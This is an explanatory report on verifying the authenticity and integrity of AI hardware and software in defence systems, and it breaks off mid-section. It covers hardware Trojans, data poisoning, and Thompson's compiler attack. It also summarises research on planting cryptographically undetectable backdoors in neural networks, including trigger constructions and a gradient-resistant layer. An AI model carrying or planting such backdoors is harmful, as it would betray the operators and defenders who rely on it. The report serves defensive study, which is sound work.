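# Verifying the authenticity and integrity of AI hardware and software in defence systems

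## What a defence AI system is made of and what verifying it means

A defence AI system is a weapon, sensor or planning tool that relies on a trained model for part of its work. Defence contractors usually assemble one from chips they buy, software that companies and volunteers maintain, and models they adapt after other people have trained them. Verifying such a system means finding out whether each component came from its stated maker, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether it is trustworthy enough for its mission. This work draws on engineers' long experience with fake electronic parts, on software security, and on newer research into how attackers corrupt machine learning.

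A small, hypothetical reconnaissance drone films the ground and recognises vehicles on board, without sending its video to a distant computer. The recognition runs on an accelerator, a chip built for neural network calculations. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives NVIDIA's Jetson as an example of the low-power devices that do such work away from a data centre. The accelerator sits on a circuit board with memory, a radio and a camera connection. Firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, starts and controls the board. A machine-learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the software library that executes the model, runs above the firmware. The model came pretrained from a public repository, and the drone's contractor trained it further on training data made up of labelled pictures of military vehicles.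 An outside company runs the service that delivers updates.

Eight national cyber agencies divide the supply chain of an AI system into six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published this guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), dates the US release to 13 March in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* (2026).

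The drone fits the scheme fairly well. Its vehicle pictures are data, its framework is software, its accelerator, board and firmware are hardware, and the update company is a third-party service. Infrastructure would include the machines on which the contractor trained the model. The agencies cover infrastructure and hardware together in one short chapter because they consider most of the risks similar to those of ordinary computers, with some extra exposure through the accelerator's drivers and firmware. They wrote for large organisations and governments in general, and a military buyer has to examine the chip much more closely.

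### The path of a chip

Engineers write the accelerator's design in a hardware description language, add ready-made blocks from other firms, and use design software to translate the whole into a list of logic gates and then into a layout, the drawing from which a factory makes the chip. Few design firms own such a factory, called a foundry. *ATTRITION* (2022) cites a US Department of Defense figure from that year that 88 per cent of microelectronics fabrication takes place overseas. After fabrication, a packaging firm seals the silicon in its case, a tester checks that it works, and someone loads secret keys into it, a step called provisioning. Distributors then sell the chip to a board maker, which supplies the drone's builder.

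A hardware Trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip's circuit. It typically has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which is the harm that follows. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor whose instruction decoder has been altered so that the processor stops executing anything when it receives one particular sequence of software instructions. If that processor were in a radar's control unit, an attacker could switch the radar off. The trigger could also be a radio signal, a sensor reading or a count of clock cycles. The chip works normally until the trigger occurs, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out that a later software update cannot necessarily repair the fault.

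Germany's cyber agency commissioned a study in which Sisejkovic and colleagues scored the opportunities for inserting a Trojan at each stage. Their effort score is based on how hard it is to understand the design in the form the attacker has, from 1 for readable code to 5 for a finished device. They halve it if the attacker works at a site outside the design owner's control. Their impact score is 1 at a trusted site and 2 elsewhere, and they double it if the attacker can change the design directly.

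| Who holds it | In what form | What they could do | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design owner | Readable code | An employee or a doctored design tool adds a Trojan | 1 | 2 |
| Outside design house | Readable code | Staff add a Trojan | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry | Layout | Staff alter the drawing | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry | Silicon | Staff change the electrical properties of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
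| Packaging and assembly firm | Finished chip | Staff hide an extra part, such as an antenna, in the package | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment maker that resells the device | Packaged device | Staff swap a genuine device for an infected one | 2.5 | 2 |

The study concludes that outside design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. This result follows partly from its formulas, which halve the effort and double the impact of any attack at an outside site. The scores rank opportunities for attack, but they are not measurements.

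Still, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached a similar order by a different method. It divided a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, and scored how bad a conspiracy between people at several stages would be. With every relevant insider taking part, the threat of a Trojan scores 10. Without the manufacturer it falls to 8, and without the designer to 6. Designers know which inputs almost never occur and can choose one as a trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry that an inspector might notice. The point about added circuitry seems weaker for a foundry that only modifies existing transistors. The paper also treats the tester as critical, because a corrupt tester can let bad chips through without inserting anything.

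The two studies disagree about the later stages. Rekhi and colleagues hold that Trojans can enter only before packaging, while Sisejkovic and colleagues also count the hidden antenna and the swapped device. The distinction matters little to the drone's buyer, who receives an infected part in either case. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit comes from a configuration file that the user loads, so the circuit can be changed even in the field. The drone's board might well use one to handle the camera. NSA's guidance on these chips, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), lists among the threats an adversary who swaps that file on the finished equipment, one who substitutes a modified version of the design software, and one who compromises the system's assembly or the loading of its keys.

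The NSA issued a separate threat catalogue for custom chips in August 2026, with 18 categories of compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, a chip-technology company, says a companion report considers threats from the first design requirements to delivery and user documentation.

A counterfeit part is one sold as something it is not, such as a used chip re-marked as new or a lower grade labelled as a higher one. A dishonest distributor can sell counterfeits without any knowledge of circuits. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) ranks them as the most common hazard of an untrustworthy electronics supply chain. The seller usually wants money and is not trying to sabotage the drone, but the drone is still lost if a worn-out chip fails in flight.

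### The path of a model

More people have access to the recognition model than to the chip, and changing the model takes less equipment. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, follow a model from data collection to maintenance in service. The contractor gathers vehicle pictures, some of them from public or commercial collections, and pays people to label them. A picture supplier or labeller can poison the data, which means altering it so that the trained model misbehaves. A crude way to do this would be to label some tanks as trucks. Scripts then crop and rescale the pictures, and a compromised software library at this step could add noise to every picture.

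Training also relies on a framework, training machines and a pretrained model that others made. Whoever produced the pretrained model may have trained it on poisoned data, and an intruder with access to the file can change the model's parameters directly. Some model file formats can also carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the file, so someone who uploads a malicious file to the repository can attack the contractor's computers without changing the model's behaviour.

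Before the model goes on the drone, engineers shrink it, for instance by rounding its parameters from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Smith and Ingram cite several research groups that built attacks triggered by side effects of this rounding or compression. Tests on the full-size model can then miss behaviour that appears only in the version on the drone. Once the drone is in service, the update company or anyone who breaks into that company's systems could replace the model or the firmware. If the contractor retrains the model on pictures from missions, the enemy can also influence the training data by choosing what to place in the camera's view.

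Several of these routes can lead to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce an example from a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in which a model mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. For the drone, the trigger could be a pattern painted on a lorry's roof. The model would label every other vehicle correctly, and an acceptance test would miss the backdoor unless it happened to include the pattern. The eight agencies also list two simpler kinds of model poisoning, one that degrades performance in general and one that biases particular categories. Ordinary accuracy tests are more likely to detect these.

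### Authentic, unaltered, recorded, fit to trust

When a supplier calls a component "verified", the word can stand for the answer to any of four questions:

- Is it authentic? The component comes from the maker named on it.
- Is it unaltered? Nobody has changed it since that maker released it. This property is its integrity.
- How was it made? There is a record of its provenance: where it came from, who worked on it, and with what materials and tools.
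- Is it fit to trust? It does what the mission needs and nothing harmful.

Cryptography works well for checking the authenticity and integrity of files. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the drone's model produces a completely different hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. The contractor computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the hash the developer published. This works only if the contractor received the published hash through a secure channel, because an intruder who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash next to it.

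A digital signature addresses that weakness. The developer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The developer's software calculates the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. The check does not protect the buyer if a thief has copied the private key, or if the buyer has accepted an impostor's public key as the developer's.

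Hashes and signatures also have practical limits. When the contractor rounds the model's parameters to fit the drone, this creates a new file with a new hash, which the original developer never signed. The contractor has to sign the new file, and the buyer is then relying on the contractor's care. The accelerator's circuit has no hash. Inspectors can compare a chip with a reference sample known to be good, but two genuine chips always differ slightly, so deciding whether they match takes judgement, unlike comparing two hashes.

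Every check on the drone can succeed even if its components are compromised or faulty. If someone slipped backdoored pictures into the training data before release, the developer signed a backdoored model in good faith, so the signature is valid and the hash matches. The eight agencies warn that checking hashes and signatures "only verifies integrity against the source" and misses any change made before publication. Likewise, the accelerator can come from the right company in an unopened box, with authentic markings and keys, and still contain a Trojan from the foundry. A component can also be bad without any attacker. For example, an authentic model trained only on summer photographs may overlook vehicles under snow.

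Provenance records help with some of these cases, which is why the agencies ask buyers to require bills of materials, lists of a product's components. A record can show which datasets went into the model, but not whether the pictures in them were trustworthy. A check on the maker's identity alone can also miss used chips sold as new, because they did come from the maker whose name they bear.

Whether a component can be trusted depends as much on its use as on the component itself. The same accelerator might be acceptable in a training drone but not in one that picks targets for artillery. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases the level of assurance a component needs on how critical it is to the system and on the national impact if the whole system fails or an enemy subverts it. Rambus makes a related distinction between trust and assurance. The US Department of War accredits "Trusted"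 suppliers, but some steps in a chip's life happen outside their premises, so a programme needs separate evidence about those steps.

### What is particular to defence

A hospital or bank that buys AI faces most of these problems too, but its likely attacker is a criminal who wants a return on the investment. A hostile state can spend years on one target, place people in several companies and put legal pressure on firms in its territory. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack of this kind. An employee of the design owner reveals that a processor will go into the control unit of an aircraft. The outside design house adds a Trojan that waits for a radio signal and then blocks the processor. The packaging firm hides an antenna in the chip's case, and an employee of the aircraft builder makes sure the infected chip goes into the intended airframe. Sisejkovic and colleagues think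 a joint attack like this may be likelier than one by a lone insider, though when they wrote in January 2023 they knew of no confirmed Trojan of any kind outside research. They add that a company that found one might not disclose it.

Military equipment also stays in use for a long time. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built by 1962, while commercial chipmakers move on to new products every few years. Once production of a part stops, the maintainers of an old system have to redesign the board or search for remaining stock, often among independent brokers. Rekhi and colleagues note that discarded chips often end up in new hardware at this stage, with worse quality and performance. Even if the drone serves for only a decade, its accelerator could go out of production and the company behind its update service could change hands in that time.

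In the field, the drone may have no connection for days because the enemy is jamming its radio or its crew is maintaining radio silence. During that time, it cannot check with a server whether a signing key has been stolen, or download a corrected model. Everything it needs to check its own software must be on board before take-off, and news of a compromised component may not reach it until after the mission.

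The enemy will also eventually recover one of the drones. Sisejkovic and colleagues include end users among the untrusted parties for a similar reason, since someone with physical access to a device can reverse engineer the chip and extract secret keys. Smith and Ingram describe an attack that recovered entire neural networks by monitoring unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor. Once the enemy has the drone's model, it can take its time finding which paint or netting makes the model classify a tank as a bus. If every drone in the fleet carries the same secret key, anyone who extracts it from one drone has the key to all of them.

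## Formal results on what checking a component can prove

A valid signature on the drone's firmware does not prove that the firmware does what its source code describes. Source code is the text that programmers write and reviewers read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture that an executable can be sabotaged even if reviewers find nothing wrong in any source code.

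### The compiler that reinfects itself

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a self-reproducing program, which prints an exact copy of its own source code. Thompson's example holds a list of numbers that encode the rest of the program. It prints the list once as numbers and once as text, and the two printouts together make up the source. Such a program can contain any amount of extra code, which it also copies.

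He then explains how a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the source of the next. Suppose its programmers want the symbol \v to stand for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses \v, so they write the number 11 in the compiler's source, compile it, and install the result. The new compiler translates \v to 11, so they can then replace the number in the source with \v. After that, the number is only in the executable.

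The attack combines these two ideas. Thompson added code to the compiler that detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept an extra password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added more, built on the self-reproducing program, that detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both additions into the output. He compiled this source once, installed the executable and deleted both additions from the source. Every compiler later built from the clean source with that executable contained both additions.

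Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that his attack could have used any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to detect. He got the idea from an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to a 1974 evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, and reports that Thompson tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the attack.

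### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler's reply to Thompson develops a suggestion that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The tester needs the suspect compiler's executable, its source, the source of the "parent" compiler that supposedly built it, and a trusted compiler from somewhere else. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the suspect compiler's source.
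3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

A different compiler made the program from step 1, so its machine instructions differ from those of the original parent. But both have the same source, so they should produce identical output from identical input. If the suspect executable contains code that its source lacks, the comparison fails. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under stated assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately sabotaged one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

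The main assumption is that the tester has a trusted compiler. Wheeler uses "trusted" to mean that there is justified confidence that the compiler contains nothing that would change the result of this particular test. It can be slow and even contain other malicious code. The tester needs the same confidence in the machines, the comparison program and the way the files were obtained. The parent compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, something harmless, such as a date stamp in the file, can cause a mismatch. A match does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

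The assumption about the machines and their tools is harder to satisfy than it looks. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) altered strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. The Linux distribution NixOS runs strip on almost everything it builds, including new copies of strip. They planted one altered copy among the ready-made programs from which NixOS builds everything else. No build or functional test failed, and the alteration spread to 3,790 of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip.

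Diverse double-compiling would miss this attack if the tester replaced only the compiler, because the same altered strip would process both binaries being compared. Wheeler's theorem still holds, since it assumes a trusted environment and an altered strip violates that assumption. In practice, the tester has to replace far more than the compiler. Independently rebuilding the whole program also misses the attack if every builder starts from the same altered copy of strip. Some projects try to shrink the starting set of prebuilt programs until people can audit all of it.

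### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The drone's recognition model has no readable source to compare it with. Its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, came from a training run, so a tester can only try inputs or study the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every such tester. Their trainer keeps a secret key that can be used to flip the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

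They proved undetectability in three settings, each under an assumption that cryptographers believe but have not proved:

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier, however trained | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, infeasible to reverse |
| All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | No efficient algorithm finds fairly short vectors in every lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions |
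| All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard: finding a hidden direction, with few non-zero entries, along which random data vary unusually |

The backdoor designed to evade a tester who can only query the model adds a signature checker to the model. The attacker uses part of the input as a message and another part, such as the last bits of some pixel values, as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Forging one is infeasible even for someone who reads the weights or has collected many triggered inputs. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, because this construction does not hide it.

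Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Further training would then not remove the backdoor. A contractor who retrained such a model on its own vehicle pictures would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights takes a subtler method. In a random Fourier feature network, the hidden layer computes many random weighted sums of the input and takes the cosine of each. Training adjusts only the weights w that combine the cosines:

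h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the random vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the vectors from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, so every term changes sign and the answer flips. Anyone who could detect the pattern could also solve the lattice problem. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for the construction that needs only standard numerical libraries.

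The drone's recogniser almost certainly has many layers, all of them trained, so only the query-only theorem covers it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs about visible weights do not carry over because they require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can describe the weights of pretrained models that way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to far more general networks, but relies on cryptographic scrambling that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, but gives a formal proof only for an idealised case.

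The lattice construction also has a weakness that its inventors did not analyse. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues does give the owner such power, and it works in deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The construction requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, and later layers that roughly preserve distances, which rules out ordinary classifiers. The key also has a different effect, making the model treat two very different inputs as nearly the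 same. That could matter for a system that matches pictures against a library of known vehicles. In small experiments, the planted pairs were about a billion times closer than any that the search algorithms found. At that strength, the statistical proof no longer applies, and Bogdanov and colleagues only conjecture that the backdoor would stay hidden from efficient tests.

In all these constructions the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. A firm that only labels the drone's training pictures can do less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers whose rule reaches the model only through the labels. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, both triggered and ordinary, can reconstruct the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.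 In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction either both succeeded or both failed. This helps a defender who already holds triggered inputs, perhaps after an incident, but not one who is trying to find out whether a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

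*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that does not try to detect sabotage. It is compared to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The defence builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some unknown inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and adds the two answers. An attacker who sabotaged one particular sum cannot predict which sums the user will request. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

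The corresponding defence for a model picks random inputs on a straight line through the original input. It extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points, repeats the process and takes the median. This works if the true output is close to a linear function of the input. The basic version loses accuracy in proportion to the number of input values. For a million-pixel picture, the model's typical error must be about 20 million times smaller than the error the buyer could accept in the final output. A refined version greatly reduces this loss when the noise in the true labels is harmless. Similar results exist for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

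Vehicle recognition is not known to fit any of these cases. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, whereas photographs are a tiny, irregular subset of all possible pixel patterns. Even where the method applies, it guarantees only an answer close to a clean model's, and a clean model can still be wrong about a particular lorry.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss two other remedies. One averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger change that survives it. The other has the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm using random numbers supplied by the buyer. This would stop the trainer tampering with those numbers, but it suits only a buyer who is just renting computing power, because a buyer who also relies on the supplier's expertise has no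 agreed algorithm to check against.

### Sampling parts and interpreting alarms

The most thorough chip inspections destroy the chip, so the buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of a large lot, and the buyer destroys n randomly chosen chips in an inspection that never errs. All n chips are clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, the buyer would have to destroy 299 chips if f = 1% and 2,995 if f = 0.1%.

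If all 299 parts are clean, the buyer knows that a lot with at least 1 per cent altered parts would have failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the lot is 95 per cent likely to be clean. Sampling is even less practical for small military orders, because the test destroys a larger share of the parts. In a lot of 1,000 chips with ten altered ones, the buyer would have to destroy 258 to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. If an enemy had altered a single chip meant for a particular aircraft, the buyer would have to destroy 950.

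If an inspection catches an altered chip only half the time, the number of parts needed in the earlier example rises from 299 to 598. Extra parts may not help at all if the alteration is in the masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print the circuit. Every chip then has the alteration, so one perfect inspection would be enough to find it. But an inspector who overlooks it in one chip will probably overlook it in the next, and a reference sample from the same masks has it too. Detection therefore depends on the quality of the inspection, which laboratories have measured.

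Tests on models usually leave the model intact, so a buyer can test every one. The difficulty is then false alarms. Assume, purely for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test flags 95 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

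Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2 per cent. If the buyer had reason to think that one model in ten had a backdoor, 68 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct, so intelligence about a supplier can help more than a better scanner. A second test with the same error rates would raise the figure from 2 to about 27 per cent if its errors were independent of the first test's. A pass is more informative than an alarm here, because only about one in 19,000 models that pass has a backdoor.

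Passing a test gives no such reassurance if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, because any efficient test then flags backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate. If the test flags 5 per cent of each group, one in 1,000 flagged models has a backdoor, and so does one in 1,000 passed models, the same proportion as before the test.

### When suppliers work together

These calculations assume an honest inspector and a sample that the supplier could not influence. A conspiracy can violate both assumptions. In their NIST white paper of 30 June 2025, Rekhi and colleagues scored conspiracies by removing one conspirator at a time and judging how much the threat shrank. By design, the scale ranks combinations without measuring how much worse one is than another, so a buyer cannot convert a score into a probability. The analysis contains no theorem.

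The ranking also depends on what the conspirators want. The white paper's other case is the theft of a chip design protected by logic locking, in which designers add gates that keep the chip from working properly until someone loads a secret key. The manufacturer is a strong adversary even alone, because it has seen many designs. It is stronger still when working with a user who has a working chip to experiment on. The designer and the people who load the keys don't need an attack, since they already have the design or the key. A buyer who secures the design stage against Trojans has therefore not protected the design from theft later in the supply chain.

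Rekhi and colleagues argue that more conspirators can insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes notice. This argument seems incomplete, because extra Trojans help the attackers only if a buyer who finds one goes on using the chip. If inspectors independently miss each Trojan 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of three escapes is 14 per cent. But if the buyer rejects the chip after finding any Trojan, all three must escape, and the chance of that is only 1 in 8,000.

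### What a buyer can do with a proof

A buyer can use the contract to ensure that some of the assumptions behind these proofs hold. It can choose the trusted compiler, supply the random numbers for training, and pick a sample of chips after delivery to send to a laboratory that the supplier did not choose. It cannot control other assumptions, such as the hardness of lattice problems or how closely vehicle recognition resembles a polynomial.

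The impossibility results also assume the most capable kind of attacker, one who has access to the weights or the training process and can use cryptography. They do not show how many such attackers exist, and scanners can still be useful against someone who only mislabels pictures of tanks. But if a model comes from an untrusted trainer, a buyer cannot treat a clean test result as proof that no backdoor exists, however many inputs the test included.

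## Laboratory tests of finding altered circuits in chips

The number of chips a buyer must destroy in testing depends on how often inspectors miss an altered one. Researchers have measured this by planting small changes in circuits and having colleagues or software search for them. The results depend heavily on how small the circuit's features are and on what the inspectors know about its design.

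### How inspectors examine a chip

Most digital chips consist largely of standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation, such as reversing a signal. The cells lie on the silicon at the bottom of the chip, under many layers of metal wiring. The layout file the designers send to the foundry lists the type and position of every cell. An inspector with this file can check whether the finished chip contains the same cells in the same places.

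Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, milled the back of a chip and dissolved the remaining silicon until they reached the cells. A scanning electron microscope took thousands of overlapping pictures, and software joined them into one. The software then flipped and stretched the picture to fit the layout file, since the view from behind is a mirror image and joining the pictures leaves small distortions. It cut out the image of each cell and compared it with the image of another cell that the layout file lists as the same type. A cell that looks different from others of its listed type may be a substitute.

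This test destroys the chip. The inspector needs no reference sample, but does need the layout file, which the maker of the drone's accelerator would be unlikely to share. To check the wiring as well, the inspector must remove and photograph the layers one at a time. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes stripping an entire chip this way from the back. Chipmakers name generations of manufacturing processes after lengths such as 10 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean finer features, which take longer to photograph. If each pixel covered one square nanometre and took two microseconds, a single microscope beam would need 23 days to photograph one square millimetre of one layer.

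Testers can check a chip without damaging it by comparing its power use or timing with that of a reference sample. They run the same inputs through both chips and record the current each draws or the time its signals take. A Trojan's extra gates use a little power and can slow nearby signals even while it is dormant. The testers average many runs to reduce noise, then check whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between genuine chips. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) lists that variation among the method's main weaknesses, along with its poor ability to locate a Trojan. Ten extra cells in a chip of 1.5 million make up less than a hundred-thousandth of the circuit, so normal variation can easily hide their effect.

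In logic testing, the tester feeds inputs to the chip and checks the outputs against the specification. It is cheap, and factories already do it to find defects. But an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary tests will almost never produce. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Researchers therefore look for inputs that activate the signals a chip rarely uses. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing tools for this need the circuit description, which lists the chip's gates and connections.

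Software can also search the circuit description before anyone makes the chip. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes tools that look for parts of the circuit that hardly ever switch, and others that try to prove a security property, for example that a secret key never reaches an output. Engineers have to write these properties by hand, so a proof covers only the ones they thought of. These tools can find a Trojan inserted by an outside design house, but not changes the foundry makes afterwards.

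| Method | Destroys the chip? | What the inspector needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing layers and imaging | Yes | Layout file | High: special equipment and days of work per chip |
| Comparing power or timing | No | Usually a reference sample | Low per chip, after calibration |
| Logic testing | No | Correct outputs, and usually the circuit description | Low |
| Searching the circuit description | No, it needs no chip | Circuit description, sometimes a trusted version of it | Computing time and engineers' time |

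Obtaining a reference sample is also difficult. A buyer could record the power use of a few chips, then image them, which destroys them. If the images match the layout file, the recordings can serve as the reference for the rest of the batch. A buyer of off-the-shelf chips does not have the layout file and so cannot use this method.

Some researchers try to do without a reference by grouping similar chips. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2021 method that groups them by power use. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) similarly uses images of a circuit's magnetic field, taken with a diamond sensor. Grouping suits a batch in which an attacker has altered only some of the chips, because those should stand out from the others. If every chip has the same Trojan, however, none will look unusual.

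### Forty planted changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues tested imaging on four complete chips from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed the chips during earlier doctoral research, so the team had the layout files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that nobody could add Trojans to the finished chips, so Moos changed the files instead. A "blue team" then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what the changes were or where they were.

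Each file contained ten changes. Four replaced a working cell with a filler cell, which only fills a gap, so that the real chip appeared to contain logic added by the foundry. The other six replaced a working cell with a different one of the same size, so that the foundry appeared to have substituted a cell. Across all the files, the changes affected 40 of 3,410,580 cells. The team released the pictures and altered files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* so that others could try their own methods.

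| Process | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Added cells were easier to find because filler cells have no vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots in the pictures. Any vias in a supposed filler cell are therefore suspicious. The detection software took another two to five hours per chip.

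There were 517 false alarms in total. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck could cover a whole row. Only seven of the 367 alarms on that chip, about 2 per cent, were correct. False alarms matter less than missed alterations, because an analyst can check each flagged cell but nobody re-examines a cell that has passed.

Six replacements per chip are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Three misses out of six are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between 12 and 88 per cent. All 18 replaced cells at the larger sizes were found, but even that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15 per cent. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas an attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

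The test covers only part of the supply chain. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout contains no backdoor and that the threat comes from manufacturing and transport. If an outside design house has put a Trojan in the layout file, the foundry will reproduce it and the chip will match the file. Sisejkovic and colleagues ranked these design houses and foundries as the greatest threats, so even a perfect imaging result would leave one of the two unchecked.

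### Cells that do opposite things and look the same

The three misses could have come from poor pictures or from cells that really look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined the same pictures to find out which. Three of them had also worked on the original test.

They compared cells by the positions of their vias. To remove noise, they lined up 50 examples of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then overlaid the patterns of two types and calculated the share of vias that coincided. For instance, two types with 12 of 16 vias in common scored 0.75. They compared only cells with different functions and equal widths, which an attacker could swap without disturbing the layout.

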